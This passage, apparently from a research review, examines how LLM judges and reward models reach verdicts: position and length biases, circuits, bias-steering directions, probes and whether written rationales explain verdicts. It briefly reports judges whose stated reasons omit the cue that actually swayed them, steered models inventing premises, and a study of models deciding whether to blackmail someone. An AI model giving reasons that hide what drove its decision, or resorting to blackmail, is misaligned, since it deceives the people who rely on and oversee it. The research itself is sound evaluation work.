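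The third target is the whole judgment. A judge that writes a rationale $v$ before its verdict prefers A with probability

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_v p(v\mid x)\;p(A\mid x,v)$$

An intervention can change which rationales the judge writes, how it turns a finished rationale into a verdict, or both. In the first section's example, wrong answer B received "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80 from three rationales, the last of which missed the addition error. The average was 0.29. If an intervention made the judge catch the error five times in six instead of two times in three, the average would fall to about 0.16, even though each rationale would still lead to the same "Yes" probability.

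Gradient attribution on one fixed rationale would miss this effect. The full slope is

$$\nabla P(A\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_v\big[\nabla p(A\mid x,v)+p(A\mid x,v)\,\nabla\log p(v\mid x)\big]$$

and the second term takes many sampled rationales to estimate. It may also be the larger one. If a rationale ends by stating its conclusion, the verdict token that follows is nearly certain, and attributing that token mostly identifies the components that copy the conclusion.

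### Why the verdict direction is not a reward direction

A reward direction separates better responses from worse ones. The verdict direction separates the label of the first response from the label of the second, so a component can score highly on it by favouring whatever comes first. Running the judge in both orders separates the two effects. If the component adds $o_c$ in the original order and $o'_c$ after the swap, then, with normalisation held fixed, its contributions are

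$$\text{content}=\tfrac12\,d\cdot(o_c-o'_c), \qquad \text{position}=\tfrac12\,d\cdot(o_c+o'_c)$$

Suppose a component contributes 1.2 towards response A when A comes first, and 0.8 towards response B when B comes first. From the first order alone, it seems to contribute 1.2 towards A because of A's content. Averaging its contribution towards A over both orders gives a content contribution of only 0.2, and the other 1.0 is position bias.

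The direction also depends on the labels, so switching from A and B to X and Y changes $d$ to a different vector. In a general model prompted to judge, preference data may never have shaped either vector. The model also uses those rows wherever the letters occur in other text.

A judge may not be about to give a verdict at the position where the researcher reads the log-odds. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told five judges with up to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single character. They checked which verdict letter had the higher logit at the first position, then compared it with the verdict the judge reached when allowed to write. For three Qwen3 judges, the most probable first token was not a verdict letter in at least one order of the two responses for 12% to 49% of pairs on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult technical questions.

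Across the 924 such pairs in the test conditions, swapping the responses reversed the forced first-token verdict in 89.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% for the written verdict. In all but two of the 829 forced-verdict reversals, the verdict favored the first response in both orders. Attributing the log-odds on these pairs would therefore mostly explain a preference for the first position. A researcher who checks only accuracy could easily miss this problem, because the accuracy of the two verdicts differed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

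Small changes to the prompt affect how often a judge starts with a verdict. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, both orders began with a verdict label in 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and in 68% when they were 1 and 2. On a benchmark of short instruction-following comparisons, the share was 100%. In samples of 300 pairs per judge, up to 5.5% of the written judgments began with one label but concluded in favour of the other. The effect on reversals comes only from Qwen3 models, because the Llama and Phi judges almost always started with a verdict.

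### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

The same judge can also give conflicting verdicts when only the answer format changes. Feldhus and colleagues looked for the source of this inconsistency in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The judges rated grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, review sentiment and response helpfulness without writing reasons.

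The method looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that accounts for a behaviour. It runs the model on two prompts of equal length that deserve opposite ratings. For a connection from a sender $S$ to a receiver $R$ at the same token position, the estimated effect on the expected rating $E$ is

$$m\,\big(S^{\text{clean}}-S^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot\nabla_R E$$

where $m$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so that pairs with opposite signs don't cancel. For connections between positions, the formula also includes the attention weight. This matters for judging, which often requires comparing separate passages.

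They then started from the corrupted run and restored the highest-ranked connections. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. For grammar ratings in Gemma-3-12B, there were about 1.46 million candidate connections, and random selections recovered almost nothing.

To separate judging from formatting, they traced a second circuit for each task, using a version with categorical answers such as "Yes" and "No". They call the components that appear in both circuits the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters. Of 17 attention heads analysed for grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three were shared, nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes/no circuit. The shared components were concentrated in the middle and later layers.

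Any two overlapping circuits have a shared part, so this division does not show that the shared part does the judging. To test what the shared part does, Feldhus and colleagues set its outputs to zero while the models answered factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, but removing the same number of random components lowered it to about 20%. In four of the five models, removing the shared part lowered accuracy less than removing random components on nearly every factual test. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, where accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18% without the shared part, but only to 56% without random components.

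This is weaker evidence for a dedicated evaluator than it seems. The random sets could come from anywhere else in the network, including early layers that everything depends on. According to the paper's appendix, the collapse in judging also came from a different procedure, which replaced the activations with ones from a text that deserved the opposite rating. That replacement should change ratings more than it changes factual answers.

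### What changes when the format changes

The section on transfer described two results from copying the shared components' activations from a top-rated run into a categorical prompt. The full results are more mixed. The table shows how often the answer changed from negative to positive.

| Model | Grammar | Logical consistency | Similarity | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
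| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer.

For only seven of 24 combinations did the answer change in more than half of the pairs, and five of those seven involve Qwen2.5-7B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most failures to the formatters. For logical consistency, for example, the categorical prompt offers three competing labels, so the copied signal may not be enough to make one of them the top choice.

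Their steering experiments point to another explanation. They averaged the difference between high- and low-rated runs on one task, then added it to the shared components during another task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from grammar ratings raised the average logical-consistency rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered ratings in all 20 control runs. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from the yes/no version of the similarity task lowered the average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08. In the other four models, the equivalent direction raised or lowered the average by less than 0.7.

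Feldhus and colleagues again attribute this to the output stage. But the rating formatter did respond when the direction came from a rating prompt, even one for an unrelated task. The shared components may therefore represent a favourable judgment differently under the two formats, or the token positions may not line up. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the formats share components than that they all use a single judgment.

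If a judge's rating and its yes/no answer disagree, an attribution of one does not explain the other, because the formatters differ and the shared components may also encode the judgment differently. If the shared-judgment account is right, comparing judges across formats partly measures their formatters, and it may be better to read the judgment from inside the model.

Feldhus and colleagues trained a direction in a single attention head to reproduce the model's own ratings and compared the result with human labels on three tasks. The expected rating, computed from the model's output probabilities, correlated better with the labels than the direction did in 13 of 15 combinations. It also beat the most probable rating in 14 of 15, so the output probabilities contain much of the information that a single rating leaves out.

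### Directions for seven biases

Surface cues are another source of inconsistent scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven kinds:

- a claim that a strong or weak model wrote the answer
- changes in length
- reports of other reviewers' opinions
- academic-style citations and other signs of authority
- changes in tone
- statements about whether the author had revised the answer
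- the author's social identity

Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, with favourable or unfavourable cues applied to the answers. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect overall. The largest drop for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.56 points, came from cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Calling this a bias is debatable, since a real report of that kind would be some evidence about the answer.

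To study how the biases are represented internally, they recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token in three open models. They selected pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points and subtracted the original state from the biased one. They then estimated bias directions with two groups of three methods. The first group summarised these differences, and the second used a boundary between original and strongly biased states. Directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.91 within a group and 0.55 to 0.65 between groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, three to five directions per bias captured most of the shift in the hidden state at layer 25.

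They then tested three unfavourable cues by steering. Adding a bias direction to the hidden state of an unmodified answer reproduced the biased scoring, while subtracting it from a biased answer returned the score to near its original level. Random directions of the same length had effects at least ten times smaller, and at least 93% of outputs remained valid scores. A direction for a different bias had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one.

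The last result suggests that part of each direction is specific to its cue and part is shared by several cues. The shared part may simply lower scores, because the selection kept only pairs whose scores had changed. For the reviewer notes, the intervention was at layer 31 of a 32-layer model. Little computation follows that layer, so the result gives almost no evidence about how the judge processes the cue. The same is true of Nadaf's concept vectors at the last layer of a scalar head. Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change scores, not that the judge normally uses them. Finding out how the judge normally processes a cue would require tracing pathways, as Mukherjee and Sitaram do for position and length.

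The directions remained predictive on new questions. A linear classifier used the hidden state's projections onto them to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in fitting, it ranked a degraded case above a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 85% on familiar benchmarks. A more complex classifier fell from 93% to 75%. A language model that read only the text reached 63%, but it was not trained on the judge's past scores, so the gap cannot be attributed to access to activations alone. The new benchmarks used the same seven kinds of cue, so the test does not show that the directions transfer to new biases.

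### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

Unlike the other reward signals, a generative judge can give written reasons that appear to explain its verdict. Whether they do depends first on whether the judge writes them before or after the verdict. In a model that generates text from left to right, reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. They could still describe its causes accurately, but the evidence suggests that they don't.

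In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to responses and asked six judges to choose a response and then give a reason. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. The date never appeared in either judge's reasons. For factual answers, it appeared in 46% of Gemma-3-27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

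Mentions are an imperfect measure because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model can repeat a hint and then reject it or reason independently of it. Leaving the label out is more informative here, because a label that changes so many verdicts should appear in a complete account of them.

Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, so they require a different test. For a fixed model and prompt, the probability of the verdict depends only on the text written so far. If two sampled rationales lead to different probabilities, their wording must have caused the difference. This alone proves little, since a rationale that ends with "so Response B is better" will lead to "B". A useful test is to change the reasons that appear before any statement of preference, let the judge finish, and compare the verdicts. A second test is whether a probe can predict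 the verdict before the judge writes anything.

| | Verdict changes with the reasons | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Not decodable beforehand** | The reasons help to form the verdict | The probe may have missed an early decision |
| **Decodable beforehand** | The judge has an initial leaning that the reasons can overturn | The reasons probably justify a decision already made |

### Evidence on reasons that come first

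The most common version of the first test removes the reasons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), asking for a verdict alone generally made judges less consistent. On hard comparisons, consistency got 52% worse for a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B, but stayed the same or improved for DeepSeek-V3. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that its judge agreed more with human annotators when the score came before the explanation.

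Removing a judge's written reasons shows whether writing them helps, but not whether they are the reasons behind the verdict. *CRoS* (2026) makes a related objection, that cutting reasoning short confuses the reasoning's causal role with the effect of losing information. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and found that handwritten replacements had effects near zero, while alternatives sampled from the model had much larger ones. If a judge's verdict doesn't change after a handwritten edit, the judge may therefore just be recovering from text it would never have written.

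In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) varied how judges produce reasons. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries in three ways: giving a verdict with a brief explanation, working through criteria first, or writing notes with quotations and then scoring from those notes, which they could no longer edit. Redundant padding in one summary shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of verdicts towards that summary with the direct method, 9 to 14 with criteria and at most 2 with fixed notes. Reasoning first thus made the judges more susceptible to this surface cue unless their notes were fixed.

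The fixed notes also made judges declare ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons between near-equal summaries, which leaves fewer verdicts that could change. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They report that misleading labels changed the explanations by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, the two explanations would have a cosine similarity of about −0.5, which is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The explanations may well have changed, but that figure does not reliably measure how much.

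Most evidence for the second test comes from models solving problems, not from judges. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), probes could predict after only a few tokens of reasoning whether a model's final answer would be correct, though they may partly have been detecting easy questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering a model towards a wrong answer made it either invent false premises or state true ones that did not support its conclusion. So a model's reasons can follow from an answer it already represents, at least when steering has put that answer there.

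For judges, the comparison by Villuri and colleagues offers partial evidence. In 420 of the 924 pairs where a judge did not start with a verdict letter, the forced and written readings differed on whether swapping the responses reversed the verdict, so the letter logits at the first position did not determine the written verdict. A probe might still find that verdict elsewhere in the hidden state. Accuracy on these pairs was near chance with either reading, so writing changed many verdicts without clearly improving them.

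A judge can also recognise that evidence conflicts and still give a one-sided verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges factual claims with evidence on both sides and the option to answer "conflicting". The judges still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of 150 such claims. In a separate conversation, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way. A correct analysis in a judge's text therefore does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

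### Training judges to give better reasons

Ordinary training does little to connect the two. If a judge $\pi$ earns a reward of 1 for the correct verdict $a^*$ and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\pi(a^*\mid x)$$

This formula does not include the rationale. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) use it to show that two judges can earn the same reward while giving very different reasons for the same verdicts.

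Some teams therefore reward the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the reasons match human ones. *R-Align* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the judge identified the factors an expert considered decisive. Sun, Bai and colleagues score the rationale without needing a reference explanation. They score whether each claim has support, whether the rationale covers the important differences, and whether the verdict follows from the verified claims, then take the geometric mean of the three scores.

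A Qwen3-8B judge trained with their method got 52.0% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders, compared with 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone from the same data. For a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 42.6% and 39.1%. Better reasons accompanied somewhat more reliable verdicts, although the training did not directly reward consistency across orders.

All three approaches measure whether the reasons would justify the verdict to a reader. A judge could choose a verdict first, then write sound and complete reasons for it, and still get the highest score. Resampling a judge's reasons before and after this training would show whether its verdicts had become more dependent on them.

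## What probes recover that the reward output does not show

A judge's verdict is a single token produced after many layers of computation, so the activations may contain information about the better answer that the verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same tools to look for this information in generative judges and scalar reward models, so their study is one of the few direct comparisons between two kinds of reward signal.

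### One toolkit for 64 evaluators

The study covers 64 open-weight models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Of these, 50 are generative judges from 21 model families, 9 are scalar reward models, and 5 are very large judges used only to check the effect of scale. Interventions need access to the model's layers and more memory, so Mukherjee and Sitaram ran them on 41 of the judges and 5 of the reward models.

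They read each judge's preference between two answers in four ways:

- The verdict is the verdict token with the higher logit.
- The order-averaged verdict combines the logits from both orders of the answers, which cancels a constant position bias.
- The lens probe applies the logit lens at every layer $\ell$ to get an early estimate $\hat v_\ell$ of the verdict, then combines the estimates as $\sigma(b+\sum_\ell a_\ell \hat v_\ell)$.
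- The residual-stream probe is a logistic regression on the 48 directions along which the hidden states vary most.

Both probes learn their weights from human labels while the judge stays frozen. The lens probe has only 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers.

### Wrong verdicts on adversarial comparisons

The main test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark. In this part, the worse answer looks better on the surface. The 50 judges' order-averaged verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time on average, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance. On the easy part of the benchmark, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%. The lens probe reached 75.8% on the adversarial part, and the residual-stream probe 84.6%.

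On this benchmark, however, simply choosing the shorter answer is right 0.799 of the time. The probes might have learned that rule from the labels. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features $s$ of each pair, such as length, position and formatting. They then subtracted from the probe's inputs $\phi$ whatever a linear regression could predict from those features:

$$\tilde\phi = \phi - \hat B s$$

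A residual-stream probe trained on $\tilde\phi$ still reached 0.686, compared with 0.507 with shuffled labels, so roughly half of the original probe's margin over chance survives. The shuffled control rules out overfitting, but not a surface cue that the nine features miss or that affects the activations nonlinearly. In a further check on a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

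A trained probe can also gain accuracy from a judge that is reliably wrong. If a judge is right on 30% of pairs, putting a negative weight on its verdict gives 70% accuracy. This inversion seems to explain only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on LLMBar, a reader restricted to the final layer scored 0.582, while one using all layers scored 0.738.

### A length score that predicts the gain

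Probing helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a "surface-confound score" to predict where it will help. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two answers being compared. They computed it for eight benchmarks of paired answers.

| Benchmark | Length only | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
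| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the single-order verdict. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one was dropped. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run with a different random seed (0.95). The order-averaged verdict is a fairer baseline because the probes also see both orders. Against that baseline, the average gain shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07, but the figures in the table give the same rank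 correlation.

The length-only classifier beats the lens probe on LLMBar and both probes on RewardBench 2. Length predicts the label on these benchmarks, and a classifier whose only input is length learns this more easily than a probe, which has to pick length out of activations that encode many other things. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that the length-only classifier would make a poor judge, since it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and falls to near chance on JudgeBench. The probe needs those labels too, and on JudgeBench it does no better than the order-averaged verdict. The probe's advantage over the length-only classifier is the accuracy it retains after surface features are removed.

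The correlation also arises partly by construction, because the score measures how well a classifier can learn the labels from length, and a probe with access to length can learn the same rule. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted the label with an accuracy of 0.980. After these features were removed, the probe's accuracy was only 0.086 above its shuffled control. Much of the large gain on that benchmark may therefore come from length. A stronger test would be to check whether the score also predicts the gain that remains after removing the surface features.

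### Single answers scored against a rubric

If surface cues cause the gap between activations and verdicts, the gap should close when a judge scores one answer at a time, with no second answer to compare it with in length or position. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this prediction on Samiksha and Pariksha, two benchmarks in Indian languages with human rubric scores. The table gives the correlation with the human scores.

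| Benchmark | Judges | Judge's own score | Best layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The probe has no advantage, as predicted, but the judges' own scores don't correlate with the human scores either. The result is therefore consistent with two explanations: the judges' outputs may already reflect everything they represent, or nothing in this test may predict the labels. Each benchmark supplied only 80 scores, which is very few for training a probe and leaves a standard error of about 0.11 on a single judge's correlation.

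Related work suggests that LLM judges agree with people to some extent on tasks like these. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with people on two Indic benchmarks. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the agreement between people.

### Where interventions change the verdict

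Mukherjee and Sitaram tested where a judge's activations begin to determine its verdict. They ran each comparison in both orders, copied the hidden state just before the verdict from one run into the other at ten depths, and checked whether the verdict changed. The "causal decision depth" is the earliest depth at which the verdict changed for most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested on that judge.

The patch worked at a median of 0.58 of the way through the network, while the logit lens didn't show the final verdict until 0.91. The patch worked earlier than the lens in 34 of 39 judges. So a middle layer can hold information that later layers use but the lens doesn't yet show, which is the mismatch described in the section on transfer. The test doesn't identify that information, because swapping the answers changes both which content comes first and the letter of the preferred answer. The copied state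 might carry a preference or just the letter about to be written.

Position and length biases run through parts of the network that can be located. Ablating the attention heads most involved in position bias reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced it by 51% on others. Projecting a length-related subspace out of the residual stream moved a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

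Removing the length bias didn't improve agreement with human labels. If the bias were the main reason for the wrong verdicts, agreement should have risen. Other factors may have caused the wrong verdicts, or the projection may have removed useful information along with the bias.

The weak agreement between direct attribution and ablation, mentioned in the section on transfer, was widespread, with a rank correlation below 0.5 in 95% of judges. Attribution peaked around layer 30, while the effect of ablation peaked around layer 18. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced 82% of the biased effect to indirect paths, which direct attribution leaves out.

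### The same tools on scalar heads

Attribution and ablation agreed about as poorly in the scalar reward models (0.32) as in the judges (0.31). Mukherjee and Sitaram first obtained a much higher figure from cached activations, but it was an artefact of a random head.

Simple algebra shows how a meaningless head can produce near-perfect agreement. Suppose one estimates the effect of removing component $c$ by subtracting its output $o_c$ from the stored final state. For any vector $w$, trained or random,

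$$w\cdot h - w\cdot(h-o_c) = w\cdot o_c$$

The right-hand side is the direct attribution, so the two rankings agree regardless of how the reward model works. Only rerunning the later layers can reveal indirect effects.

In the scalar models, as in the judges, a middle layer tracked the human labels better than the output did. The correlation with the labels was 0.055 for the reward and 0.355 for the best layer. Picking the best of several dozen layers tends to inflate that layer's correlation, unless the layer is picked using separate data. The gap of 0.3 is probably too large to come from that choice alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

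These results support transfer between the two kinds, particularly of the finding that direct attribution is unreliable. However, they come from interventions on only five reward models, and the probe accuracies in the table above come only from generative judges. The study includes no process reward models or implicit rewards.

### Which fitted probes carry over

The lens probe can run on a judge it was not fitted to because each input is an estimate of the verdict at a given depth, whichever judge it comes from. Used this way, the probe helped on only one of three benchmarks, LLMBar, where a probe fitted to the other 49 judges beat the new judge's own verdict in 78% of cases.

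Adding answer length to the probe's inputs raised the gain on LLMBar from 0.08 to 0.32. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't count this as transfer of internal structure, because length nearly determines the label there. A surface cue such as length can easily make a probe appear to transfer.

Probes transferred even less well to new benchmarks. The loss of 0.29 reported in the section on transfer came from moving a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, possibly because the probe had learned a relation between length and quality that doesn't hold on RewardBench 2. Only a probe trained on several datasets together helped on a new dataset, and its gain was 0.03.

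### Reading all the layers of a judge

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the layers more conservatively. Their method, LAGER, keeps the judge's own output matrix. At each layer it reads the logits $z_\ell(s)$ of the possible ratings $s$, combines them with weights $w_\ell$, and takes the expected rating:

$$P(s)=\frac{e^{\sum_\ell w_\ell z_\ell(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\sum_\ell w_\ell z_\ell(s')}},\qquad \hat s=\sum_s s\,P(s)$$

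The weights are either equal or tuned once per judge on a small set of human ratings, then reused on every benchmark. On three benchmarks of single answers with human ratings, the average rank correlation over six judges was 0.43 for the most probable rating and 0.45 for the last layer's expected rating. Equal weights on all layers raised it to 0.48, and tuned weights raised it to 0.50. About two thirds of the improvement over the expected rating therefore needed no labels, although equal weights made one judge worse.

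The improvement was larger when the judge gave a rating directly (0.067 on average) than when it wrote its reasons first (0.027). In two judges with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, agreement with people was highest at layers 20 to 30 and fell at the last layer. Lai and colleagues suggest that the last layer loses evaluative detail because it is specialised for predicting the next token.

LAGER's gain conflicts with the null result on rubrics, since LAGER also scores single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that reading activations should help wherever the output stage introduces errors, and that surface cues are only one source of these. Poorly calibrated rating probabilities would be another. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the length score a less reliable guide, because LAGER helps on a task where the reasoning behind the score predicts no gain.

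In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the same answers ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which caused many ties. They then compared written ratings from 1 to 10 with three scores taken from inside the model. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on pairs, then the average correlation with ratings of single answers.

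| Judge | Written rating | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| Prometheus-7B | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.00 / – | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

For Phi-4, the expected rating does as well as the probe on pairs and better on single answers, so a researcher gains nothing by training a probe. The probe helps most with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging that doesn't follow the prompts for the other two scores. Prometheus's zeros reflect a badly chosen explanation target, because the researcher reads the probabilities at a position where the model isn't about to write a rating. Villuri and colleagues found the same problem with verdict letters.

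### Six qualities inside reward models

Probes can also test for properties more specific than overall preference. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, which tests reward models for six such properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the response, using about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per property, and the hard version has three.

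One 8-billion-parameter scalar model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version, and a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from a similar Llama model averaged 75.2%. They conclude that reward models capture human preferences. But even their baselines had been through reward training, so the comparison doesn't show what that training added. Running the classifiers on the original language models would show the difference.

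Some accuracies may also reflect the balance of the labels. On complexity, five of the 16 models had the same score, 90.9%, which would be expected if their classifiers always chose the more common label.

MRMBench includes a DPO-trained model, Tulu-2-DPO-13B, which had the highest average accuracy of the three 13-billion-parameter models on the easy version (76.9%). The classifier runs on this model without changes, but it reads the state at the end of the response, while the implicit reward depends on the states before each token. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show what raises the implicit reward.

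Wang and colleagues also infer which properties a prediction relies on. They group the hidden states of example responses for each property, compute the centre $c$ of each group, and treat a small distance $\|h-c\|$ from a new response's hidden state $h$ as evidence of reliance on that property. But the reward depends only on the projection of $h$ onto the reward direction, while the distance weights all directions equally. If the reward direction is $(1,0)$ and a group's centre is $(0,5)$, responses at $(0,5)$ and $(0,9)$ lie at distances of 0 and 4 but have the same reward. A small distance therefore doesn't show that the prediction relies on the property, and an intervention would be needed to show that.

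Distance from the centres seems useful for flagging unusual responses. Ignoring rewards for responses far from every centre during reinforcement learning raised the policy's win rate from about 57% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%.

### A description of the evaluator or a new one

A probe trained on human preferences is itself an evaluator. Consider a logistic regression, without a constant term, on the difference between the hidden states of a chosen and a rejected response. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, its loss is

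$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(w\cdot(h_c-h_r)\big)=-\log\sigma\big(w\cdot h_c-w\cdot h_r\big)$$

This loss is the one used to train the scalar reward head in the first section, but with the rest of the network frozen. Kirin (2026) makes the same point in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, noting that the probe scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. A researcher who trains such a probe is training a small reward model on top of the system under study.

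This explains why preference probes transfer easily across kinds of reward signal. The same new head can be attached to a scalar model, a process reward model, a DPO-trained policy or a judge, and in each case it measures how well a linear function of the activations predicts human choices. This measurement means the same thing for every system because it doesn't depend on how the system produces its own reward, which is also why we learn little about that reward from it.

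Probes, like other evaluators, can be biased. The first version of Kirin's paper reported that a small network reading a language model's hidden states picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, but the test always put that reply first. With the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, because the network had learned to favour the first position. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was 64.7%. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% once Kirin stopped testing it on mirrored copies of its training pairs and ensured the inputs included the end of each conversation, where the replies differ.

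The judges' results also suggest that much of the probes' gain comes from training on labels. On LLMBar, an untrained average over all layers reached 0.461, barely above the order-averaged verdict, while the trained probes reached 0.758 and 0.846. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the untrained lens was wrong at every depth on adversarial items. The layers held information that a probe trained on labels could use to build a better verdict, but not a correct verdict that the last layer discarded.

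Rankings of the judges also suggest that a probe does not mainly describe its judge. If it did, judges with better verdicts should have better probes. The correlation between the rankings of the 50 judges by verdict and by probe averaged 0.55 over the eight benchmarks and was only 0.20 on LLMBar. The two rankings had different top judges on seven of the eight benchmarks.

The most direct test of whether a judge uses what a probe found is to remove it. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with five judges from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer and asked for a verdict again. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by at most 0.03. They take this as evidence that the judges don't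 use the direction when they evaluate.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Maiya and colleagues note that other directions may carry the same information, and that the probe read the state after the prompt had named a choice, whereas a judge forms its verdict before that. The direction also came from the last layer, and earlier layers may encode a preference differently.

Their other probe is fitted without labels. They ran each prompt twice, ending it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They subtracted the average final hidden state for each ending, took the difference between each prompt's two states, and used the direction along which these differences varied most. Human choices can't shape this direction, although someone still has to decide which end of it means "better". In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe's F1 score on a given dataset was almost the same whichever of the other five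 datasets they fitted it on. On a test of common sense about time, for example, it scored 0.95, while probes trained on labels scored between 0.67 and 0.96.

The label-free direction is therefore more likely to be something the model represents by itself. The judge still may not use it, since the removal test gave the same null result for this probe.

A new evaluator is no drawback if the goal is only better scores. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of small language models as a cheaper replacement for large judges. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses human ratings to correct a frozen judge's hidden states at one layer, without claiming to describe the judge. On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small policy with DPO, and its accuracy was 0.463 with a judge's verdicts as labels, 0.787 with the probe's labels and 0.825 with human labels.

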